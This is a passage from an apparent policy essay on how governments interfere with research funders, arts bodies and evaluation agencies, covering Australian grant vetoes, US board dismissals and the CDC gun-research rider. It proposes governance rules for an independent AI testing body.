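|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Brendan Nelson | 3 | Reportedly poor value for money | A newspaper broke the story, but the ARC would not name the grants |
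| 2005 | Brendan Nelson | 7 | Reportedly poor value for money | The number, but again not the names |
| 2017–18 | Simon Birmingham | 11 | None at the time | Nothing until a Senate hearing in October 2018 |
| 2020 | Dan Tehan | 5 | National security | The number, but not always the grounds |
| December 2021 | Stuart Robert | 6 | Poor value and not in the national interest | The news came out on Christmas Eve |

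All four ministers belonged to the conservative Coalition. Apart from Tehan's five, every rejected project was in the humanities or social sciences.

People knew about the first vetoes, but not which projects had been blocked. When Senator Kim Carr asked the ARC in February 2005 to identify the three projects, its chief executive, Peter Høj, answered, "We would prefer not to." The exchange appears in the Australian Senate's *DEST Question No. E491_05* (2005).

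Nelson also wanted the experts' decisions vetted before the list reached him, and according to Times Higher Education, he asked the ARC's board to set up a "community standards committee" to do this. When the board refused, Nelson said he would abolish it, and he set up his own scrutiny committee of lay people. One member, the columnist Paddy McGuinness, tried to have him reject 27 projects, then 26, according to the *News & Views item* (2006) from the science policy site TFW, and Nelson vetoed seven.

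Parliament abolished the Australian Research Council's board in 2006. The government presented this as part of a general reorganisation of public agencies, though it may have wanted the change anyway. The academics' union had valued the board as "a buffer" against politicians, and for the next eighteen years the council had no board between its chief executive and the minister.

When Carr later became the minister responsible, he introduced a rule that ministers must publicly declare any grant they rejected. The rule was only a protocol, and Birmingham ignored it when he turned down 11 projects worth A$4.2 million. Nobody told the applicants that the ARC had recommended their projects. The projects came from nine universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian minister 'censored' humanities research* (2018), and included a history of men's dress and a study of Soviet cinema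 in Hollywood. By the time senators found out, Birmingham had moved to another ministry.

Birmingham's colleagues defended his veto of the 11 grants as saving taxpayers from waste, according to Times Higher Education's *Australian ministers claim public support for vetoing research* (2018). But his successor, Tehan, later funded four of them, Powell reported in *Education minister reverses research veto*. One was a fellowship on music and birdsong, which Birmingham had refused at A$764,744 (a figure given by IRU, a group of universities) and Tehan approved at A$802,750.

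Robert did give reasons for rejecting six projects, saying that they "did not demonstrate value for taxpayers' money nor contribute to the national interest", as The Conversation quotes him. They included work on literature, China and climate activism. But a Senate committee heard in February 2022 that the ARC's chief executive had already judged all six to be in the national interest, and that the council had no criteria for "value for money", according to Times Higher Education. The six were among about 600 projects that experts had selected using published criteria.

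### What could be said for the veto

In March 2022, a Senate committee with a Coalition majority advised against a Greens bill to remove ministers' veto over research grants. Its argument was roughly that ministers answer to voters for public money, and that academics who judge one another's work may share tastes that most taxpayers do not. Times Higher Education's *Don't axe Australia's research grant veto powers* (2022) quotes the committee's view that the government had a "legitimate and important role". The Australian Greens complained in *Gov and Labor team up to protect research veto* that Labor, then in opposition, also opposed the bill.

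Birmingham privately rejected particular projects after the experts had reported, which counts as political interference on every part of the working test. Accountability to voters would justify an open cut to the budget for cultural history, but it is hard to accept as a defence of individual rejections that the minister had told nobody about.

The vetoes were rare, and Robert's six were about 1% of that year's list. They did wider harm by making the experts less willing to take part, since most of them do the work unpaid. Two members of the College of Experts resigned after Robert's decision. One of them, Andrew Francis, objected to asking people for a great deal of time and expertise and then having an outsider "make a snap judgement".

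### The law of 2024

The senators who wanted to keep the veto did agree to a review of the ARC. After Labor won the May 2022 election, the new education minister, Jason Clare, gave the job to three academics. They were not neutral about the ARC, since Margaret Sheil had run it from 2007 to 2012 and Susan Dodds later joined the board that the review proposed. Still, their evidence about the vetoes came mostly from Senate records. To their knowledge, no health minister had vetoed a grant that the equivalent medical research council recommended. The two councils chose projects in much the same way, so the ministers who vetoed ARC grants seem to have been reacting to the subjects of the research.

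The Senate passed the new law on March 21, 2024, over the Coalition's opposition, and it took effect on July 1. The table below uses the amended act (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Australian Research Council Act 2001*, 2024) for the new law and Prior and Brennan's account for the old one.

| Decision | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for applications | Chief executive drafts, minister approves | Board drafts, minister approves |
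| Most individual grants | Minister | Board |
| Large research centres and two industry schemes | Minister | Minister |
| Blocking a grant on security grounds | Minister | Minister, who must tell Parliament |
| Choosing the chief executive | Minister | Board, after hearing the minister's views |

The minister appoints all seven to nine board members. Most must have substantial experience in research or research management. Members serve for up to five years, and the minister can dismiss them only for listed causes such as misbehaviour, incapacity or an undisclosed interest.

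The minister may give the board general directions, but not about whether to approve a particular grant. This limit is firmer than the "have regard" duty in the British law on UKRI. The minister also has a say over the rules for applications. In August 2025, for instance, the board drafted changes to the rules for the main grant scheme and the minister approved them (Australian Research Council, 2025). This control is legitimate because the rules are public and general.

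The minister still personally decides on grants to research centres, which can receive up to A$5 million a year for seven years. One such grant could therefore be worth A$35 million, more than eight times the total value of the 11 grants Birmingham vetoed. The minister can also add any "nationally significant research program" to the list of schemes under ministerial control, if satisfied that it will build research capability.

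The minister must block a grant if he or she considers that Australia's security, defence or international relations require it, and may cancel a grant the board has already approved and demand the money back. The law lists what the minister must consider, mainly foreign money and foreign connections, but also allows "any other matters". Prior and Brennan suggest that this arguably still leaves the minister wide discretion. Their reading is plausible, because "international relations" could cover a grant to a historian whose book would annoy a trading partner.

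A minister who uses the security power must inform Parliament's intelligence committee as soon as practicable and put a statement before both houses within 15 sitting days, which can take months because the houses sit so seldom. The public statement must give the date, the power used and a description of the research programme. It need not give a reason, though Sheil and her colleagues had recommended that ministers state one unless security prevented it. Even so, Birmingham could not have hidden 11 rejections for a year if he had been required to report each one.

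### A law that has not met its opponents

There is no reported case of a minister blocking a grant under the new rules. This is weak evidence that the rules work, because Labor wrote them and has governed ever since, and the Coalition made all 32 earlier vetoes.

The closest thing to a test came in early 2025, when Clare himself asked the ARC to investigate how a Macquarie University academic, a prominent supporter of the Palestinian cause, was using her fellowship. Politicians and Jewish groups had been criticising her. The ARC suspended the grant while the university investigated, and restored it in December. A minister may properly ask whether a researcher is following the terms of a grant, and a suspected breach is a reason to check. But the rule against directions did not protect her, because it covers only formal directions about whether to approve a grant. Michelle Donelan's letter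 to UKRI had fallen outside the British law in the same way.

The act requires an independent review of the board's functions, size and membership in the financial year that began in July 2026. The review does not have to cover the security power.

### The arts money of 2015

From 2013, the law governing the Australia Council, the national arts funder, similarly barred the minister from directing the council about support for a particular artist or company. George Brandis, the Coalition's arts minister, got around this restriction without breaking it.

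In the May 2015 budget, the arts minister, George Brandis, moved about A$105 million over four years from the Australia Council to a new National Program for Excellence in the Arts, run by his own ministry. He could not tell the council whom to fund, but he could approve grants from his own programme. The council, which had no warning, cancelled a round of grants and suspended its plan for six-year funding. Brandis had protected the 28 largest performing arts companies, so the loss fell on individual artists and small organisations.

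Brandis argued that a single funder had become a closed circle and that artists it turned down deserved somewhere else to apply. This argument has some merit, because a second funder can correct the first one's prejudices, and several countries have more than one. But if the second funder is inside the minister's office, its decisions are subject to a politician's prejudices instead of a panel's.

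The money came back in stages:

- In September 2015 a new prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, replaced Brandis as arts minister with Mitch Fifield. A Senate inquiry was by then collecting more than 2,000 submissions, most of them hostile to the transfer.
- In November Fifield returned A$32 million, a little under a third of the total, and renamed the fund Catalyst.
- In March 2017 he closed Catalyst and returned most of what it had not yet committed.

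The reversal of the transfer came too late for some companies. In May 2016, with its budget still reduced, the council had announced its new four-year grants, and dozens of small organisations lost their regular funding. No court or statute brought about the reversal, which followed protests from artists, a Senate inquiry and a change of minister.

A future education minister could try something similar with research by declaring a large new "nationally significant" programme, steering the ARC's money towards it and approving every grant personally. Parliament could normally strike down the declaration, but this safeguard would work only if the government lacked a majority in at least one house.

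### Six days in February

The council's successor, Creative Australia, had the same legal freedom when it chose an artist for the 2026 Venice Biennale. On February 7, 2025, it announced Khaled Sabsabi, a Lebanese-born artist from Sydney, with Michael Dagostino as curator. A panel of experts had picked them from a shortlist.

On February 13 the opposition's arts spokeswoman, Senator Claire Chandler, asked in Parliament why the government was sending Sabsabi to Venice. She pointed to a 2007 video that used footage of Hassan Nasrallah and to another early work with images of the September 11 attacks. Nasrallah led Hezbollah, which Australia lists as a terrorist organisation. The board met that evening and voted unanimously to withdraw the invitation. It said a long and divisive argument would put public support for artists at risk.

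Tony Burke, the arts minister, had phoned Creative Australia's chief executive that day. Both men said that Burke had not asked for the withdrawal, and nothing published contradicts them. The board had reason to act without an order, because a federal election was months away, the opposition was attacking, and a publicly funded body had reason to fear becoming a campaign issue. John Frohnmayer had much the same reasons for his vetoes at the American arts endowment in 1990.

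After the board's decision, one of its members, the artist Lindy Lee, resigned, as did senior visual arts staff. The other shortlisted teams called for Sabsabi's return. Creative Australia commissioned an outside review from the consultancy Blackhall & Pearl, and on July 2, after the election, the board reinstated both men.

The review found a series of missteps and missed opportunities, rather than a single failure or person to blame. These had left both managers and board poorly prepared to deal with criticism of the choice. Anyone who had looked through Sabsabi's past work could have predicted the attack, and a board that had discussed it in January would have had an answer ready. Instead, when an angry senator raised an old video, the board's members had to make a decision the same night.

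A legal right to refuse instructions does little when a board would rather not use it, and the law could not stop Creative Australia's board from acting out of its own alarm. A waiting period of, say, 14 days before the board could reverse a panel's choice might have helped, because the board would have heard from the artists, the staff and the panel before it voted. The same rule would suit a testing body whose board comes under pressure to withdraw a published report.

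### The marked-up letter

In August 2026 the Australian Parliament set up a committee on AI with members from both main parties. On October 12 it wrote to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese with early recommendations. These included placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

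The next day David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that the prime minister's office had checked the letter before the committee sent it. The news agency AAP saw a marked copy, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026) reports that Pocock said he was worried the committee's work was "being used to serve a political purpose".

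The committee's co-chairs, Labor MP Jo Briskey and Liberal senator Jonno Duniam, responded by insisting that it was working independently, and Briskey said the aim was "getting above politics". AAP's story includes no reply from the prime minister's office and does not quote either co-chair denying that an adviser had marked the draft.

The evidence for the markings is good, because journalists saw them, but it is much less clear whether they affected the letter. Pocock himself complained that the chair had no time to consider changes, so the letter may have gone out as the committee wrote it. Duniam belongs to the opposition and had little reason to protect Albanese's staff. Committees also sometimes check with a government that a proposal is workable. But an adviser to the person receiving the advice had gone through it privately, line by line, before other members of Parliament or the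 public could read it. The committee could settle most of the argument by publishing the marked draft beside the letter it sent.

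## Boards, appointments and dismissals

In nearly every body that ran into trouble, a single politician or department chose the leaders and could usually dismiss them too. The table gives the appointment and dismissal rules for six of those bodies and for the National Science Board, which sets policy for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds basic science.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Term | Who can dismiss them |
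|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | The Commerce Department | None fixed | The department |
| UK AISI | Ministers | None fixed in law | No rule specific to the institute |
| National Endowment for the Arts | The president, with the Senate's consent | Four years for the chair | The president, at will |
| Corporation for Public Broadcasting | The president, with the Senate's consent | Six years | In dispute when the corporation closed |
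| Office of Technology Assessment | A board of 12 members of Congress, half from each party | Up to six years for the director | The board |
| Australian Research Council | The minister appoints the board, which chooses the chief executive | Up to five years for board members | The minister, for listed causes |
| National Science Board | The president | Six years | The president, who dismissed every member in April 2026 |

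Only OTA's rules kept either party from choosing or dismissing the head by itself.

### Where the body sits

When a testing unit belongs to a department, the department can replace its head by an internal decision, as it did with Collin Burns. The government can avoid this by having an outside organisation employ the head. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory that the Commerce Department would pay for and an outside organisation would run under a long-term contract. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way, and the Energy and Defense departments rely on more than two dozen similar centres.

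The proposal is mainly about recruitment. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap on pay for nearly all government employees, and senior researchers earn five times the cap or more. A contractor could pay closer to those rates. A small version of the laboratory, with dozens of researchers, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Recent centres took about 18 months to set up after the first announcement.

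The contract could also help protect the laboratory's independence. The proposal cites an expert panel that thought the best sponsors set only the research objectives ("the what") and let the laboratory decide "the how". This division is similar to the one between legitimate control of a testing body's mission and interference in its tests. If the White House had objected to a director of such a laboratory, it would have had to pressure the contractor, which could have refused.

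But the department would choose the contractor and decide whether to renew the contract. Some contractors also have much other government business to protect. The MITRE Corporation, for example, runs one centre for the Commerce Department and another for Homeland Security. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that the Energy Department tightened oversight of its own laboratories and drew complaints of micromanagement. It also suggests that the US centre should oversee the new laboratory, so a White House that was already giving the centre instructions could pass them on to the laboratory.

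### Who nominates, and from whom

If several people appoint a board's members, no single one of them can capture it. The US Commission on Civil Rights, which has no power to regulate or enforce the law, has eight members. The president appoints four, and the leaders of the Senate and the House choose two each. The choice can also go to an official with no stake in the results. Congress did this when it had the head of its audit office appoint most of the board of the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI).

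Many laws, including the one that governs the Australian Research Council's board, also require board members to have relevant expertise. This keeps out campaign donors with no relevant knowledge, but a minister can still choose among qualified people by their opinions. Suppose 300 people in a country are qualified to oversee AI testing, and 30 of them think a test result should never delay a product. A minister who shares that view can fill a nine-seat board entirely from those 30.

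Requiring a legislature's consent to appointments makes them more visible, but it can leave seats empty. At the end of 2007, no one on the six-seat Federal Election Commission was serving a current term confirmed by the Senate. Three members held temporary appointments, two were staying on after their terms had expired, and one seat was vacant. The parties disagreed over one Republican nominee, and Republicans would not let the Senate confirm the others without him.

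### What party quotas do

More than half of the US federal agencies run by boards have a party-balance rule, usually that no party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Sceptics long thought these rules were easy to evade. President Nixon, for example, filled a seat on the Federal Communications Commission with James Quello, a Democrat who had given $1,100 to Nixon's re-election campaign.

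Devins and Lewis (2008), in *Not-So-Independent Agencies*, measured how long presidents from Warren Harding to George W. Bush took to gain control of twelve commissions. When the White House changed parties, the new president needed 13 to 14 months on average to get a majority from his own party, compared with one or two months when he succeeded a president of the same party. Presidents took 26 months on average to appoint a majority themselves. Devins and Lewis had expected members to leave early, which would have let new presidents gain control faster than this.

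One reason is that members from the opposing party stay longer. After a change of party in the White House, they left about four and a half months before their terms ended, on average, while members from the president's party left eleven months early. Some opposing-party members stayed after their terms expired, until the Senate confirmed a successor.

Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance With Bite*, tested whether presidents still choose members of the other party who secretly agree with them. They compared 578 people appointed to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014, using a database that scores political donors from −2 (most liberal) to 2 (most conservative). The average gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was 0.8 under President Carter and grew under each president after him, reaching 1.9 under President Obama. Presidents now appoint real opponents to the other party's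 seats, most likely because few liberal Republicans or conservative Democrats are left to choose from.

Donations are an imperfect measure of opinion, and about a fifth of the appointees had no score. But the trend is large, and it's hard to see how errors in the scores could have produced it.

A limit on members from one party can still fail if the law defines party membership loosely. The law allowed no more than four of the eight members of the Commission on Civil Rights to come from one party. In 2003 and 2004 two Republican members re-registered as independents, and President George W. Bush then appointed two more Republicans. Six of the eight members were then Republicans or had recently been Republicans, but the Justice Department advised that only the sitting members' registration at the time of the new appointments counted.

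Party-balance rules also help a new president from the other party gain a majority sooner. On a five-member commission where one term ends each year, a president who serves eight years can leave five allies behind if there is no balance rule, and a successor from the other party has to wait for three of their terms to end. With the rule, the successor inherits three opponents and two allies, and gains a majority as soon as one opponent's term ends. Devins and Lewis think presidents have more influence once they have a majority than they used to, because members vote with their party more reliably.

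For a testing body, the main benefit of a party quota is that some board member will probably object loudly if the majority tries to suppress a result. The risk is that members may come to see themselves as representatives of their parties. Feinstein and Hemel measured only members' opinions, and they caution that nobody can yet say whether mixed boards make better decisions. I would prefer a board of statisticians and security engineers who were never asked which party they support.

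### Eight seats every two years

Congress created the National Science Board in 1950 with 24 seats and six-year terms. It staggered the terms by having eight of the first members serve for two years, eight for four and eight for six, according to notes to the federal code on Justia. Eight terms have ended every second May since.

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the next eight terms were due to expire on May 10, 2026. Those terms had begun in 2020, during his first presidency. If he had waited for terms to end, he would mostly have replaced his own appointees in 2026. He would have reached a majority, with 16 of the 24 seats, only in May 2028, about eight months before leaving office.

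A government can fill a share of a board just by waiting for terms to end, and that share is roughly its time in office divided by the length of a term. A four-year government can fill about two thirds of a board with six-year terms. Terms have to be longer than eight years to keep its share below half. The table compares the National Science Board with a nine-member board whose members serve nine-year terms, one of which ends each year.

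| Time since the president took office | National Science Board seats filled | Nine-seat board, seats filled |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0 of 24 | 1 of 9 |
| Two years | 8 of 24 | 2 of 9 |
| Three years | 8 of 24 | 3 of 9 |
| Four years | 16 of 24 | 4 of 9 |

A single early resignation from the nine-seat board would let a government that serves four years appoint a fifth member, giving it a majority of appointees. A British government that lasted a full five years would reach that majority without any resignations.

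### The emails of April 24

The table assumes that members stay until their terms end. On April 24, 2026, the White House personnel office emailed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board to dismiss them. *National Science Board Dismissed* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural science associations, prints the full two-sentence message, which gives no reason. NTD's *National Science Board Members Removed, Says Top Democrat* (2026) reported that some members' terms were due to end on May 10, 16 days after the dismissal.

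The board had already been losing influence. NSF had lacked a confirmed director since April 2025, and the board's chair, Darío Gil, had left to run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Keivan Stassun, one of the dismissed members, said the White House had been ignoring the board's authority and dictating NSF's policies (Mervis, 2026, *Trump Fires All 24 Members of National Science Foundation’s Governing Body*).

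*Administration Explains National Science Board Firing as Criticism Grows* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the White House gave a legal reason for the firing a week later. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court had limited the powers of officials not confirmed by the Senate. Congress stopped requiring Senate confirmation for the board's members in 2011, but the board still had powers over NSF.

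The legal question is real, but it doesn't explain the dismissals. In *Arthrex*, the Court let a Senate-confirmed official review patent judges' decisions, and the judges kept their jobs. Julia Phillips, another dismissed member, said the board knew about the ruling and had been careful to present its positions as recommendations. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, said the administration should have worked with Congress to change the law. She also pointed out that Trump had appointed a third of the members, which makes it harder to see the dismissals as a purge of the other party's appointees.

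Staggered terms gave the board no protection, because they only slow down a government that has to wait.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Two months later the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to force presidents to wait. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members serve seven-year terms. The law let the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired both remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

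On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who use that power act for the president, who must be able to dismiss them at will. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive power. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's members from dismissal at will.

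Roberts's argument is partly about democracy. He wrote that when officials use power badly, people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that officials the president can't control tend to become more obedient to Congress. The argument is strong for a regulator that can fine a company billions of dollars, but weaker for a laboratory that publishes test scores, because the scores don't oblige anyone to do anything.

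The ruling might not apply to such a laboratory. Roberts wrote that an agency with no executive power need not fall under the rule, and that Congress may still set up independent agencies to help with its own work. He cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could therefore probably protect the head of a body that only tests AI models and reports what it finds from dismissal, especially if the body belonged to Congress, as OTA did. Protection would be much less secure in a unit of the Commerce Department, whose staff answer to a member of the president's cabinet.

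Giving the body legal power over companies would probably end its members' protection from dismissal. Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power whenever it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties. Licensing models or blocking their release would clearly count, and ordering a company to hand over a model probably would too. Congress would then have to choose between testers with legal powers and testers whom the president cannot dismiss. It could get some of both by creating a regulator under the president that can demand models and a separate laboratory that tests them, but the regulator could still prevent testing by not passing models on.

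The limits of the president's removal power remain unsettled. On the same day as *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court upheld the removal protection of the Federal Reserve's governors in *Trump v. Cook*, citing the central bank's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes that ruling as a narrow finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether presidents can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service. The engineers at the US centre may therefore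 be less secure than they were.

Congress can still set rules for how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority of votes, before an agency acts. Both rules make it harder to act, which suits an agency that might act rashly, but the greater risk for a testing body is that someone stops its work. A president who can dismiss members could do that by leaving too few to meet, as the White House nearly did to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in April 2025.

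In *The Executive's Takeover of Independent Agencies*, Devins (2026) doubts that this legal detail matters as much as politics. He argues that Congress had largely accepted presidential control of the agencies whatever the Court decided. The dismissals from the National Science Board partly support his view, because the members of Congress who objected were in the minority and could do little about them.

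### Acting heads

A government can avoid defending a nominee in public by leaving a post to an acting head. Acting heads have usually not been through a selection process and can lose the job at any moment, which makes it harder for them to refuse a request. Some, like Arvind Raman at NIST, also have another full-time job, which leaves them little time for the work.

The usual way to prevent gaps is to let members stay until a successor arrives, but this also rewards delay. A party that likes the departing member can block every replacement, and one that likes having an acting head can decline to nominate anyone. A time limit deals with both problems if something happens automatically when it runs out. For example, a deputy the board has already approved could take over at once, and the board could choose a permanent head if the government had not done so within six months.

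### Ties to AI companies

Nearly everyone who can test an advanced model has worked, or could work, for a company that makes one. Many also own shares in these companies. If a tester holds $2 million of stock in her former employer and a bad report would lower the share price by 5%, publishing the report would cost her $100,000.

A ban on former company employees would leave very few candidates. It is more practical to require them to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer for two years. The period has to be the same for every company. Otherwise a government could use the rule to exclude former employees of a company it was quarrelling with, as happened to Burns according to the press reports.

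The rule should also cover jobs that promote the industry from inside government, such as Jade Leung's work on sites for data centres.

### Hungary's permanent trustees

The best objection to protecting board members is that a government can appoint its allies and then protect them from the voters. Viktor Orbán's government did this in Hungary. In 2021 it handed most of the state universities to foundations and chose their first trustees, who included serving ministers and other politicians from his party, Fidesz. The trustees had no fixed terms, and the boards could generally fill their own vacancies. Changing the law on the foundations required a two-thirds majority in Parliament.

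The government said that universities would be more flexible outside the state. The change made them harder to control only for ministers from parties other than that government's.

In December 2022 the EU's member governments banned new EU funding for the Hungarian foundations and their universities because of conflicts of interest. Ministers left the boards, but the European Commission judged Hungary's later rule changes insufficient, and the ban stayed in place. It hurt students and researchers, who lost access to new exchange places and research grants, more than it hurt the trustees.

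Orbán lost the election of April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite the law. With an ordinary majority, Magyar could not have dismissed the trustees, and they would have stayed in office longer than he did.

The nine-seat board has a milder form of the same fault. If one government creates it and fills all nine seats, the next government can replace only four members in four years. Devins and Lewis noticed that American presidents sometimes accept independent commissions because choosing the first members lets them influence policy long after they leave office.

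Making members easier to dismiss would solve this problem and bring back the one that the National Science Board had. It is better to change the three things that made the Hungarian boards so hard to dislodge:

- Terms should be fixed and not renewable, so that every appointee eventually leaves.
- Several authorities should appoint members, starting with the first board, and the board should never choose its own.
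- Dismissal should be possible for serious causes, through a process that no single party controls.

### A specimen board

The board below is for a body that tests AI models and reports on them. The numbers could vary.

| Feature | Rule | Case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A separate body set up by law, with no power to license, fine or block | *Trump v. Slaughter* |
| Seats and terms | Nine members, nine years each, one term ending a year, no second term | National Science Board |
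| Appointments | Three by the government, three by the legislature with the opposition's agreement, three by the audit office | PCORI; Hungary |
| Expertise | At least five members with experience of testing, security or statistics | Australian Research Council |
| Party | No quota, but nobody who has held party office or a political post in the past five years | Commission on Civil Rights |
| Director | The board chooses, after an open competition, for six years | Office of Technology Assessment; Collin Burns |
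| Dismissal | For listed causes only, after a hearing before a court | *Trump v. Cook*; Hungary |
| Vacancies | The deputy takes over at once, and the original appointing authority has six months to fill a board seat | Federal Election Commission; US centre |
| Company ties | No shares in AI companies, and no part in decisions about a former employer for two years | Collin Burns |
| Reversals | A 14-day wait before the board can withdraw a published report | Creative Australia |

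The three appointing authorities would take turns filling one seat a year. In any four years, the government would fill at most two seats, and the government and the legislature together at most three. Over five years, the two would fill at most four of the nine seats, so the design would also work in Britain, where a parliament can last five years. The same three authorities would choose the first nine members, whose first terms would range from one to nine years.

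If a president dismissed every member anyway, splitting the appointments would still help, because he could refill only three seats and so could not fill the board with obedient members. The board would be left largely empty, so the law should let the director continue work it has already approved when too few members remain to meet. In the United States, however, these protections depend on the first row of the table. If a court decided that the body used executive power, its members would probably lose their protection from dismissal, and the appointments made by Congress might also be invalid.

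## Choosing the work and publishing the results

Politicians can steer a public evaluation body without changing its board. They can attach conditions to its funding, insist on approving its reports before release, or delay or classify them. Staff who expect trouble may also drop a subject before anyone asks them to. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has experienced all of these except classification.

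### One sentence about guns

In the early 1990s the CDC's injury centre funded research on gun deaths alongside its work on car crashes, fires and drownings. The gun research cost $2.6 million a year, about 6% of the centre's budget. The National Rifle Association, the main lobby for gun owners, wanted to end this research.

In 1996 Congress passed an appropriations rider, a condition in a spending law, under which none of the centre's money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". It became known as the Dickey amendment, after Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican. In a debate published in the Congressional Record, David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, recalled that Dickey had first proposed a broader text meant to end the CDC's research on gun control. Obey and a Republican colleague, Bob Livingston, then sponsored the narrower sentence that passed. In its report on the bill, the committee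 accepted that the CDC might need to collect data on gun violence and asked only that the research be objective.

Dickey's other amendment moved $2.6 million from the injury centre to a programme that trains health workers for areas with too few doctors. Supporters of the research tried and failed to reverse this on the House floor. The final law gave the centre its money back but reserved it for work on traumatic brain injury (Kellermann and Rivara, 2012, *Silencing the Science on Gun Research*).

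The critics had a real complaint. Dickey told the House that the centre was funding political advocacy, and his allies cited a newsletter, partly funded by the CDC, that recommended picketing and lobbying. A group that Dickey said the centre sponsored had turned a doctor away from a meeting because the doctor's organisation did not regard handgun violence as a public health crisis. Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, replied that the programme had passed three outside reviews. A ban on spending research money on lobbying is still legitimate control, because it is public and applies generally. The cut is harder to defend, because it matched to the dollar what the centre spent on one unpopular subject.

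### Why the research shrank further than the words required

The rider did not forbid research, and the CDC briefly continued to fund gun studies. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the injury centre at the time, understood the rider to mean, "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable" (quoted in Greenberg, 2018, *Spending bill's gun research line*). Rosenberg lost his job in 1999, and funding for gun research then fell sharply.

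Kellermann and Rivara blame uncertainty. They say nobody knew exactly what the clause permitted, and no federal employee would risk a career or the agency's funding to find out. They are not neutral, because both had done research of this kind and a congressman had named Kellermann in the 1996 debate. But *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*, by Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, also describes officials and researchers who were unsure what they could study.

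Even a small chance of punishment could deter a cautious official. Suppose she is considering a $500,000 gun study and sees a 2% chance that Congress will respond by eliminating the injury centre's $43 million budget. The expected loss is $860,000, more than the cost of the study. She can fund a study of bicycle helmets instead without having to explain her choice. The arts endowment's decency clause gave nervous officials a similar reason to be more restrictive than the law required.

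*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found that publications declined for about a decade from the late 1990s in each of the clinical, life and social sciences. Gun killings were also falling in the late 1990s, which may explain part of the decline in publications.

Politicians later broadened the rider. In 2009 researchers funded by one of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funders of medical research, published a study of whether carrying a gun affected people's risk of being shot. Two years later Congress extended the restriction to the whole health department. In 2015 House Republicans wrote in a committee report that the restriction covered even collecting data that might lead to recommendations to limit access to guns. This was not in the law, but the people who wrote the report also wrote the agency's budget.

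Permission alone did little to bring the research back. In 2013 President Barack Obama instructed the health agencies to study gun violence, but *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counted only three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury after that. In 2018 Congress added a sentence noting the health secretary's view that the CDC had authority to do such research, but it provided no new money. In December 2019 it voted $25 million for 2020, split between the CDC and NIH, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again* (2020). That was nearly ten times the sum Dickey had moved, before adjusting for inflation. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two agencies supported most federally funded studies of gun injuries over the next three years.

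Congress did all this without repealing the rider. Rosenberg himself wanted to keep it, because it let nervous members vote for the research while assuring gun owners that none of the money would pay for lobbying. The funding is still insecure. Congress provided the same $25 million for 2026, as confirmed in a letter to senators from the neurosurgeons' association AANS. But a House committee voted in June to remove all of it for 2027, according to *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Giffords.

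A legislature could easily write a similar rider for an AI institute, such as one forbidding it to promote AI regulation. Staff might then be unsure whether reporting that a company's safeguards had failed counted as promotion. The law could prevent this uncertainty by listing what the institute may still do, such as testing models, scoring them and publishing the scores.

### The weekly report

The CDC publishes much of its research in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, which doctors and health departments use to follow outbreaks. For decades, people outside the agency saw only the titles of articles before publication. GAO's *CARES Act* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that this was an unwritten tradition.

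In May 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the CDC began sending summaries and full drafts of its journal articles to officials elsewhere in the government, including political appointees. For the rest of that year, an appointee outside the agency asked for changes to articles before publication. The agency returned to sharing only titles on January 20, 2021, the day the presidency changed hands. Experts GAO consulted thought a written rule would have helped, because the journal's staff could have cited it in response to the requests.

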